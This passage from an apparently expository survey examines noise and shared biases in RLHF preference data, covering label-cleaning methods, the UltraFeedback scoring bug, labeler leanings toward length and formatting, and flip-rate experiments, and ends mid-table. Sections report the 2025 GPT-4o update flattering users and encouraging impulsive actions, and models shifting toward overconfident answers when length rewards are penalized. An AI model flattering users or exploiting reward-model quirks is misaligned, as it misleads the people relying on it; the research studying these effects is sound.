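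The training results could come out the same way even if no labeler had made a mistake, so they don't prove that the bottom fifth is mislabeled. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response wins some close comparisons, and selecting only those pairs produces a set in which the worse response always wins. A reward model trained on that set learns the order backwards, and flipping the labels corrects the order. Such reversals made up a third of the labels in the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, more than the 25% that Wang and colleagues found.

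Differences in taste have the same effect. If 70% of people prefer the long answer about necklaces, the labels from the other 30% tend to get negative margins. A shared bias is worse, because the reward models learn it too. If most labelers reward flattery, the method flags the labels of the few who don't.

The size of a margin is more informative than its sign. Taken at face value, a margin of 5.86 gives the lower-scoring response about one chance in 350 of winning, so the "That's a tough one" pair is unlikely to be a close call. Most suspect pairs have much smaller margins, and deleting or flipping their labels can do harm. A reward model learns that a margin is small from the comparisons that the worse response wins. If a developer deletes or flips all those labels, the better response wins every time and the fitted margin grows far too large. This makes the reward model overconfident,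 whereas random flips make it underconfident.

### Tracing errors back to labels

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, start from a small validation set that the researchers trust. For each training label, they estimate how the reward model's loss on the validation set would change if training gave that label slightly more weight. If the loss would go up, the label is a suspect. Retraining the model once per label would cost far too much, so the method uses a formula:

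influence = −(gradient of the validation loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's own loss)

A gradient gives the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises a loss fastest. The last factor describes how one label pulls on the parameters, and the first describes how the validation loss changes when they move. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss. Its inverse converts the pull into the resulting change in the parameters, which is smaller in directions where the other labels constrain them more.

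Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made influence functions practical for language models by compressing the gradient for each pair from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing a dataset of 100,000 pairs then takes about 11 hours, compared with nearly 29 for an earlier method.

To test the method, they planted errors at known locations in a set of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one version, they flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won. In the other, they had language models rate how sycophantic each response was, meaning how much it flattered or agreed with the user, and flipped 4.17% of the labels to favor the more sycophantic response. The validation sets favored the opposite kind of response. The set for length had 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was both helpful and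 short, and the set for sycophancy had 171 pairs in which it was helpful and objective.

Given one planted flip and one other label, both chosen at random, the influence score ranked the planted flip as more suspicious 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other scoring methods did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results may slightly understate the method's accuracy, because HH-RLHF has errors of its own and any that the method finds are counted as false alarms.

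The results depend heavily on the choice of validation set. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but when Min and colleagues took the validation pairs from HelpSteer2 instead, the success rate dropped to 62%. The validation set also determines which labels count as errors. If the preferred response in every validation pair is short, a label that favors a long response will tend to look harmful, even if the labeler had a good reason for it. This could be a problem with real errors, though it isn't with planted ones.

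Min and colleagues therefore ran the length version on the original HH-RLHF labels and had people inspect the 100 most suspicious ones, along with 100 chosen at random:

| | Mislabeled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspicious labels | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random labels | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method finds mistakes at more than three times the rate of random inspection. But the people who checked the 100 labels it ranked as most suspect judged fewer than half to be mistakes. Flipping all 100 would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong.

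### Having people judge the pairs again

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at why labels become suspect. They compared every label in HH-RLHF with the preferences of eight reward models that scored well on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The label conflicted with all eight models on 7% of pairs, and with five to seven of them on another 19%. It matched all eight on only 37%. Harmlessness labels matched all eight less often (22%) than helpfulness labels did (42%).

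Three members of the researchers' own lab then judged 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of support. They could answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they wrote down their reasons. The researchers used these notes to sort three kinds of problem pair by cause:

| Cause | All eight models and most people reject the label | Most people say both responses are bad | People disagree with each other |
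|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mislabeling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People apply different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses are harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both are false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one pair from the unanimously rejected group, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs, while the rejected response recommends a bed and toys. The label is a mistake unless the labeler preferred the chosen response for its humor.

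Labelers disagreed over how serious a flaw was, or whether a follow-up question is better than a direct answer, and almost never because of a clear mistake. This finding, which draws on the labelers' own explanations, supports the view of Zhang and colleagues that most disagreement isn't caused by error. It also shows that a unanimous vote against a label means something quite different from a split vote.

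The sample is small, though, and the three people agreed only moderately. The answer options were "chosen is better" and "rejected is better", so if they saw those words while judging, they knew which response the original label favored.

### How many labels are wrong?

Software can also estimate how many labels in a dataset are wrong. Cleanlab, an open-source program, uses a method called confident learning. It trains a classifier on part of the data and has it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this until every item has a prediction. For each possible label, it calculates the classifier's typical confidence in that label on items that carry it. The program counts an item as a likely error if the classifier's confidence in a different label is at least the typical level for that label.

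*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives Cleanlab's results for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The range from 1% to 48% probably reflects how Cleanlab was applied rather than differences in error rates. HH-RLHF's training set has about 160,800 pairs, half the number of items in the table, and the paper's reward models learn from one response at a time. So Cleanlab apparently predicted whether each response was chosen or rejected without comparing it to the other response in the pair.

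It is often impossible to predict a preference label from one response alone. Yeh and colleagues reprint an HH-RLHF pair about the smallest breed of dog, in which the chosen response says it doesn't really know and the rejected one asks what type of dog the user means. Anyone who saw only the chosen response would guess that it had been rejected. SHP poses the same problem because its labels record which of two Reddit comments readers preferred. On SHP, the program flagged nearly as many items as it would have if the classifier had learned nothing. The three datasets with low estimates contain a rating for each response, which a classifier can predict from that response alone.

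Another reason to doubt the 39% figure for HH-RLHF is that a model Yeh and colleagues trained on the dataset correctly predicted 72% of its test labels. If 39% of those labels were wrong, a perfect judge of quality would match only 61% of them. Either far fewer labels are wrong, or many of the wrong ones follow a pattern that a model can learn, which would make them a shared bias rather than noise.

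The other methods give very different numbers for the same dataset:

| What counts as a suspect or wrong label in HH-RLHF | Share |
|---|---|
| All eight outside reward models reject it (Yeh and colleagues) | 7% |
| People judge the other response better, random sample of helpfulness labels (Min and colleagues) | 13% |
| Ten reward models trained on the data reject it on average (Wang and colleagues) | 25% |
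| At least five of eight outside reward models reject it (Yeh and colleagues) | 26% |
| Cleanlab flags the item | 39% |

The 13% is the closest to an error rate, because people looked at the pairs and could mark a tie. With 100 pairs, its margin of error is about seven points either way. The larger numbers mostly measure how hard the labels are to predict. That can be because the responses are about equally good or because the labeler has unusual taste.

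### The UltraFeedback bug

Some labels are wrong by anyone's standard. The UltraFeedback dataset contains responses to about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 gave each response a written critique, an overall score from 1 to 10, and separate ratings for qualities such as honesty. Developers turned the overall scores into preference labels and used them to train Zephyr, a popular open chatbot.

In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, was preparing to train a model called Notus. According to the Notus model card, the team sorted the data by the rating of the chosen response and saw that some of the highest-rated responses were plainly bad. When the team displayed GPT-4's critiques next to the scores, it found highly negative critiques beside a score of 10. It soon identified hundreds of such cases, reported the bug and told the developers of Zephyr, whose training data had the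 same problem. The count later reached about 2,000.

A team member, dvsrepo (2023), reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that responses with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones, "10 or 8.0 or 7.5 who knows!" Those numbers would fit a line of code that multiplied every score of 1 or below by ten, perhaps because the programmer assumed such scores were fractions.

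GPT-4 had judged these responses correctly, and the error was introduced afterwards. It was systematic, labeling some of the worst responses in the dataset as the best. It was discovered because the labels didn't match the critiques. Most preference datasets record only which response won, so if they had a similar bug, there would be nothing to check the labels against.

For Notus, Argilla picked winners by their average rating for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following instead of by the overall score. dvsrepo reported that this produced a better model. Argilla's public collection *preference datasets for dpo* includes the new labels and a later version without the prompts that overlapped with TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

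Averaging four ratings into one UltraFeedback label still involves a choice about what matters. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) points out that when helpfulness and safety conflict, a single label has to favor one of them. Someone who weighs the two differently could dispute many UltraFeedback labels that aren't the result of bugs.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* treats UltraFeedback's overall score as ground truth in its experiments because Cleanlab flagged few items. Unless the experiments used a corrected copy of the dataset, some of those scores were inverted.

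### Does cleaning produce better models?

Once developers have a list of suspect pairs, they can delete them or flip their labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on each of four datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2), in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. In the main comparison, they kept every step after the cleaning the same. They trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO, and scored the results with a reward model not used in the cleaning.

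The table below gives the average scores for the methods that use reward models or GPT-4o to look for wrong labels. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of six reward models reject the label | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
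| All six reject it | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Lowest average margins | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o rejects it | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of six reward models rejected gave the best score on all four datasets, and was the only one of the 13 methods to beat no cleaning on all four. Of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, 30 scored below no cleaning, some of them far below. Yeh and Li tried four cutoffs for the margin method of Wang and colleagues and reported the best result, which gave it an advantage. Even so, its removal version scored below no cleaning on UltraFeedback, and its flipping version scored below no cleaning on the other three datasets.

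Majority removal usually raised the average score in other setups too. It did so in 26 of 28 cases with seven other training algorithms and in 11 of 16 with four other base models.

Five of the detection methods had both a removal and a flipping version, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had rejected. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products, and the responses were generic or made up. Flipping the label on such a pair doesn't help, because neither response should be preferred. Some of the other pairs had correct labels, and flipping made them wrong.

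Majority removal may therefore work by discarding bad material, regardless of whether the labels are correct. Two of the 13 methods don't use the labels at all. They use a tagging program to choose 6,000 prompts for their complexity or variety and discard the rest. Both beat no cleaning on every dataset except UltraFeedback. The main comparison also doesn't test removing the same number of pairs at random, so it can't separate the benefit of fixing labels from the effect of training on fewer, better prompts.

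In the PKU-SafeRLHF column, removing pairs that all six models rejected cut the score almost in half, to 3.27, but also removing pairs that four or five models rejected raised it to 8.48. It is hard to see why removing the pairs most likely to be mislabeled would hurt so much on its own but not when more pairs are removed with them. Training may vary a lot from run to run, but the table has no error bars to show how much.

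### When reward models both clean and grade

Suppose the six voting models are all biased toward long answers. They will vote against many labels that favor a short one. A language model trained on the remaining pairs will write longer answers, and a grader with the same bias will score them higher. The benchmark score would rise even if every deleted label was right.

Yeh and Li tried to prevent this by grading with a reward model from outside the voting group. But that model may not be independent of the group, because high-scoring reward models typically learn from a few public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, and can pick up the same biases from them.

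GPT-4o also compared answers from the cleaned and uncleaned models on 200 prompts. By this measure, majority removal was no longer the clear winner. On HH-RLHF, its model won or tied 70.5% of the time, compared with 76% for the model trained on the most complex prompts. These rates make every method look better than it is, because a model exactly as good as the original would score above 50% when ties count in its favor.

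GPT-4o also cleaned the data in two of the methods, using the same prompt it later used for grading. This overlap could inflate those methods' grades, but it doesn't guarantee good ones. Models trained after GPT-4o removed pairs won or tied only 49% of the time on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li also had people compare answers for 50 HH-RLHF prompts and found high agreement with GPT-4o, which is some reassurance about its grades on that dataset.

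The problem is clearer when researchers also clean the test labels. Yeh and colleagues had earlier built a cleaned version of HH-RLHF by flipping a label when all eight of their reward models scored the other response higher, and removing a harmlessness pair when most of them did. Accuracy rose from 72% on the original test set to 83% on the cleaned one, but removing contested pairs makes a test easier for any model that scores responses similarly to those eight.

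Wang and colleagues tested reward models separately against the original human labels in the validation set and against GPT-4's labels. Models trained without correcting suspect labels predicted the human labels better, but models trained with corrected labels did better overall against GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected models had overfitted to noise in the human labels. But people made those labels, and a reward model is supposed to predict what people prefer. If the human labels contain a consistent taste that GPT-4 doesn't share, the correction would have removed part of what the labelers wanted.

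Yeh and Li acknowledge that without a known right answer for each pair, they can't say how many of the labels they removed were wrong or how many wrong labels they missed. They propose a benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels. This would help with pairs that have a clear right answer, but on matters of taste the verifiers would only be adding another opinion.

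## Leanings that labelers share: length, format and agreement with the user

Cleaning methods that rely on reward models tend to miss biases that labelers share. Researchers can look for these biases more directly by checking what the preferred responses in a dataset have in common. Preferred responses are often longer and more heavily formatted than rejected ones, and in at least one dataset they are more likely to agree with the user. Deciding which of these leanings are mistakes is harder, and correcting one can make something else worse.

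### Predicting the winner from its features

An audit of this kind describes each response by features, such as its word count or whether it contains a list. For each pair, it takes the difference between the two responses and fits a formula for the chance that response A wins:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is how much more of the feature A has than B, ℓ is how many more words A has, and α is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with feature differences in place of the score gap. Fitting the model gives the values of β and γ that best predict the recorded choices. If α is zero and β is 0.4, a response with one more unit of the feature is chosen over a response of the same length 60% of the time.

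In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used this formula to audit seven datasets without choosing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe the difference between two responses with 32 features, about four of which apply to any pair. A language model described each feature after seeing five example pairs, and another model checked the description against 300 more. The features predicted choices with a score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model scored 0.77, so the audit misses some of what the labels contain.

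The main difficulty is separating these leanings from differences in answer quality. If the stronger models in a dataset also write longer answers, longer answers will win more often even if no labeler cares about length. Movva and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, where correctness could decide the winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, gave each AI model its own term in the formula, so that a model's general quality wouldn't count as an effect of its style. Neither step controls for the quality of individual answers, so some of what looks like a leaning may be labelers correctly choosing the better answer.

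An audit can also miss a leaning if the responses in a pair don't differ in the relevant way. In Community Alignment, one of the seven datasets, a single model wrote all the responses and was instructed to express diverse values. The responses vary in topic but much less in style, so labelers' choices can't reveal much about a preference for formatting.

A feature that predicts which response a labeler prefers may not be the reason for the preference. Movva and colleagues point out that a model trained on the labels can learn the feature whether or not it influenced the labeler.

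### Length

The simplest audit checks how often a single feature predicts the label, without a regression. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that always picking the longer answer matches 65.1% of the human labels in one release of Arena data. The best reward model in the same test matched 77.6%, so length alone achieves more than half of that model's improvement over random guessing.

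The preference for longer replies is much weaker in some other data. The longer reply won only 52.9% of the test pairs in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026). In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses were on average only about three words longer than rejected ones.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared several kinds of labeler on the same responses. They had an AI judge say which response in each pair was more verbose, then checked how often that response won. Their measure is roughly the share of all pairs in which the more verbose response wins, minus the share in which it loses. It came to 0.16 for 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024. The MultiPref results were higher:

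| Who labeled the MultiPref pairs | Leaning toward the more verbose response |
|---|---|
| Experts, first set of labels | 0.30 |
| Experts, second set | 0.32 |
| Non-experts, first set | 0.37 |
| Non-experts, second set | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.38 |

The two sets of labels from each group are nearly identical, as expected if labelers share a leaning. Expertise reduces that leaning slightly, but replacing people with GPT-4 Turbo doesn't reduce it.

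PRISM allows a stricter test, because up to four models answered the same opening prompt and the same person scored every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 of these scores from 1,396 people. When the prompt, the person, the AI model and the other measured features were held constant, answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, the largest effect of any feature they measured. Relevance to the prompt, measured by a text-similarity program, came second at 3.69 points. A typical person's scores within one conversation span 52 points, so length explains only a modest part of why one answer scores higher than another.

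The length effect fell to 1.84 points in later turns of the conversation, where people compared two answers from the same model. Some of the larger effect in opening turns may therefore reflect differences in quality between models that correlate with length. Later turns also differ from opening ones in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much those quality differences contribute.

### Format and tone

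Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted how often winning and losing responses used various kinds of formatting. They compared nearly 50,000 Arena pairs judged by users with about 170,000 pairs from AlpacaEval, an automated test judged by GPT-4.

| | Arena winners | Arena losers | AlpacaEval winners | AlpacaEval losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
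| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contains an exclamation | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |

These are raw counts, so they include any tendency of better models to use more formatting. The audit by Movva and colleagues controls for length and still finds that headings, lists and bold text raised a response's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points in Arena data. In PRISM, the effect of lists and headings was about a third as large as the effect of length.

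Evidence about the opening words of a response is weaker. The closest feature in the table is an affirmative tone, such as the one set by opening with "Certainly!" Winners have this tone slightly more often in the other two datasets, but in UltraFeedback losers have it more often (11.7%, compared with 10.9% of winners).

To separate format from content, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took 200 responses with each feature and removed only that feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version to the plain one in 89.5% of cases and the affirmative version in 88.75%, counting ties as half. An unbiased judge would score close to 50%. This is better evidence of bias than a regression, but the judge was an AI, and people might respond differently.

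A small share of labels can make a reward model favor a format. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started from a version of UltraFeedback without bold text or lists. A reward model trained on it preferred lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the version with a list won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. So few pairs may have been enough because the original data contained nothing to contradict them.

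### Agreement with the user

The best-known evidence that labelers reward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues. They had a language model describe pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF by a list of features, including whether each response was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs, then used a regression to predict the labelers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors that labelers would choose a response. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, so the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

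Later datasets offer only partial support, because they show a leaning toward pleasant answers, and an answer can be encouraging without endorsing anything false. Movva and colleagues found that in Community Alignment, an optimistic framing that left out criticism raised a response's predicted win rate by 12 points. On Reddit, offering anecdotes and encouragement instead of practical guidance raised the predicted win rate by 10 points.

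Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring agreement by calculating how similar each PRISM response was to the participant's self-description. In later turns, this similarity had essentially no effect on ratings (−0.01 points). But the measure compares wording, and a response can share a person's vocabulary while contradicting their views.

*PRISM-X* (2026) returned to PRISM participants two years later and tested models fine-tuned on individuals' preference data. Fine-tuning raised the sycophancy of responses by 0.53 points from a baseline of 2.17, and their length by 297 characters from a baseline of 879. Preference data can evidently push a model toward agreement, but this doesn't show whether people rewarded agreement itself or something that accompanies it.

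Labelers' preferences for length and agreement can be hard to separate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Telling someone tactfully that they are wrong presumably takes more words. If labelers like both length and agreement, the two preferences partly cancel out on such questions, and an audit that doesn't control for length would underestimate the preference for agreement.

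The most prominent case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of validating doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. Findeis and colleagues cite the episode as an example of what conventional tests overlook.

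OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It said that such feedback can favor more agreeable responses, and that the update's changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This account is consistent with a shared taste for agreement, but it doesn't show that labeler bias was the cause. The ratings came from users who chose to rate a single response, and paid labelers comparing two responses might have judged differently. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data in the same update. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. Measuring how much the ratings contributed would require comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained with the new signal.

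### When is a leaning an error?

Some people want long answers. Chen and colleagues searched the comments that PRISM participants wrote after each conversation and found that 24% of the participants had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, while 7% had asked for a shorter one. The search missed most indirect requests, so the true shares are probably higher.

The effect of length was also 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, and it grew by 1.38 points with each standard deviation increase in prompt length. Someone who writes a detailed question or asks about a disputed issue may well need a fuller answer, so a developer who removed the length effect everywhere would override a reasonable preference on those prompts.

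The comments also predicted individual ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Extending the fitted line to someone who asked for a shorter answer in all of their other conversations gives a length effect close to zero. This is good evidence that part of the leaning is a preference people can state and act on. If length had swayed everyone unconsciously, their comments about it would have had little relation to their ratings.

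Other labelers may treat length as a sign of qualities such as accuracy. PRISM participants tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. Longer answers often do contain more information, but padding or invented detail could create the same impression, and few people check every claim. When this misleads a labeler who is trying to reward accuracy, the label is wrong by their own standard.

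In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of information from that of length, using GPT-4 as both writer and judge. When they pasted the same answer three times, its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost. Answers written to be thorough beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. GPT-4 seems to reward added content rather than added words, although it can still favor more content than people do. For a question about whether a tweet was offensive, it chose an essay of several hundred words, while the human voters chose a much shorter answer.

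Whether a leaning counts as an error can also depend on what the developer wants. Refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate on Arena by 31 points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues highlight for that dataset. Arena users often voted for toxic content over a refusal. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points.

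Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful Arena examples. A reward model trained on the new labels scored 37% higher on the safety part of RewardBench 2 without losing overall performance. The Arena users presumably meant what they chose, so the relabeling replaced their preferences with the developer's. That may be right for a public product, but it would be misleading to call it noise removal.

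### Removing one leaning at a time

The least intrusive correction keeps the labels unchanged and adjusts how people use them. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS controlled for length and Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, when calculating its Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and the ranking of models changed. For AlpacaEval, Hu and colleagues instead compared each answer only with a reference answer of similar length.

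Correcting these leanings during training requires changing the data or the reward. Developers can drop pairs in which the preferred response has the unwanted feature, but Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report that this discards much of the data and produces a weaker model. It also may not remove the bias, since their reward model still favored bold text after they had deleted every example that contained any.

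Another option is to correct the scores after training the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues tested two published methods on five reward models. The first, called calibration, plots reward against length for a large set of responses, fits a curve and subtracts it. The second finds the direction in the reward model's internal state that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it. In their tests, a small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best.

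On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration lowered the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to different questions were pooled. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same question. Within a question, three of the five reward models went from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones, and the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Some questions call for longer answers than others, so a curve fitted across all of them can misstate how reward varies with length within each one.

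Calibration also lowered the accuracy of the selected answers on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 71.5% to 67.9% for one reward model, though it barely changed accuracy for most of the others. Removing the internal direction worked better, bringing the within-question correlation closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improving the selected answers for four of them. One likely reason is that this method compares long and short answers to the same prompt from the start.

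The paper's main experiment used a simpler correction, a penalty on every token (a word or piece of a word). Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on UltraFeedback prompts with a fixed reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each version four times. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA, and asked the models how confident they were in their trivia answers.

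| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest length penalty shortened responses by 34 tokens and lowered trivia accuracy by 15 points. The models also became worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". In their account, when a model can no longer earn reward through length, training shifts it toward something else that the reward model scores highly. Reward models tend to score confident answers highly and penalize hedging, and hedging is also easy to cut when every token reduces the reward.

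The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of those 19 points, and higher confidence for only 4. The reason accuracy fell is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model was rewarding confidence in these responses. Their measures of sycophancy showed no significant change.

The strongest penalty also overcorrected. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average response, while training with the strongest one left responses 22 tokens shorter than before training. Accuracy varied between runs, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% under the strongest penalty. The results also come from only one small language model and one reward model. The milder penalty almost exactly cancelled the added length, and its four-point drop in accuracy was within the margin of error.

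A standard test of the reward model might not have revealed the damage, because such tests score a fixed set of responses, while training produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful correction and a harmful one can look identical on any fixed set, even to someone who knows the true quality of every response in it, because a correction's effect also depends on the language model the developer then trains.

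Methods that correct several leanings at once have the same limit. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) adjusts for features including length, vocabulary and sentiment, and its reward model scores 87.8 on RewardBench. RewardBench uses fixed pairs, so the score doesn't show how a language model trained on those rewards would behave.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train a model or select responses, then measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting responses. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough of these measurements to show that a bias had gone away rather than moved elsewhere.

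## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Researchers can't directly measure the damage that wrong labels do in a released dataset, because nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong. Instead, they add errors of their own. They start from labels they treat as correct, swap the winner and loser on a known share of pairs, train a model on the result, and test it on labels they left unchanged. Repeating this at several flip rates gives a curve of performance against noise.

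The usual conclusion that reward models tolerate a lot of noise holds for their ranking accuracy, but their margins shrink much faster. Two of the main studies disagree about whether errors on close pairs do more harm than errors elsewhere.

### Simulated teachers for robots

The design became a benchmark in 2021, in work on simulated robots. Asking people is slow, so earlier researchers had often used a simulated teacher who always prefers the better of two clips. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, called this unrealistic and added five flawed teachers:

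- "Mistake" reverses 10% of its answers at random.
- "Stoc" picks winners with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs more often on close pairs.
- "Myopic" gives more weight to the end of a clip.
- "Equal" declares a tie when two clips are about equally good.
- "Skip" refuses to answer when both clips are poor.

Each teacher has a single flaw, so any change in the results comes from that flaw. The simulator also supplies the true reward, which let the researchers measure how well a robot walked or pressed a button, as well as how well a reward model predicted labels.

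Two leading algorithms did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with the ones that skip pairs or declare ties, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. A later review, *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), goes further, concluding that both algorithms perform well only when the teacher makes no errors. On the difficult task of four-legged walking, the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the perfect one. Apparently, forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips can hinder learning even when the choice is correct.

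A flip rate of 10% was therefore enough to hurt some robots. Mistakes may compound in this setting, because the robot uses the reward it has learned so far to generate new clips for the teacher. A language reward model usually trains once, on a fixed dataset that is often much larger.

### Ranking accuracy falls slowly

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest test on language data, using four datasets and four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each reward model kept when the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels.

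| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Researchers concluded that flipping labels doesn't affect performance until 30–40% of them are flipped. Scores on the chat and safety questions in RewardBench, a public test of reward models, followed the same pattern.

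These percentages understate the damage, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. Suppose a reward model's original accuracy is 70%. If it keeps 95.4% of that, it scores about 67% and has lost a sixth of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 78.9%, it scores about 55% and has lost three-quarters of that advantage. So Llama2-7B was not robust on HH-RLHF. The chat version of the same model did much better, possibly because its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

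Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied HH-RLHF in more detail, alongside experiments on whether people and AI judges notice swapped choices. Wu trained 56 reward models, using two base models: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. Each condition had five runs of DeBERTa and three of Gemma. The results for DeBERTa on 8,552 unaltered test pairs were:

| Training labels flipped | Accuracy lost, in points | Test pairs on which the preferred response changed |
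|---|---|---|
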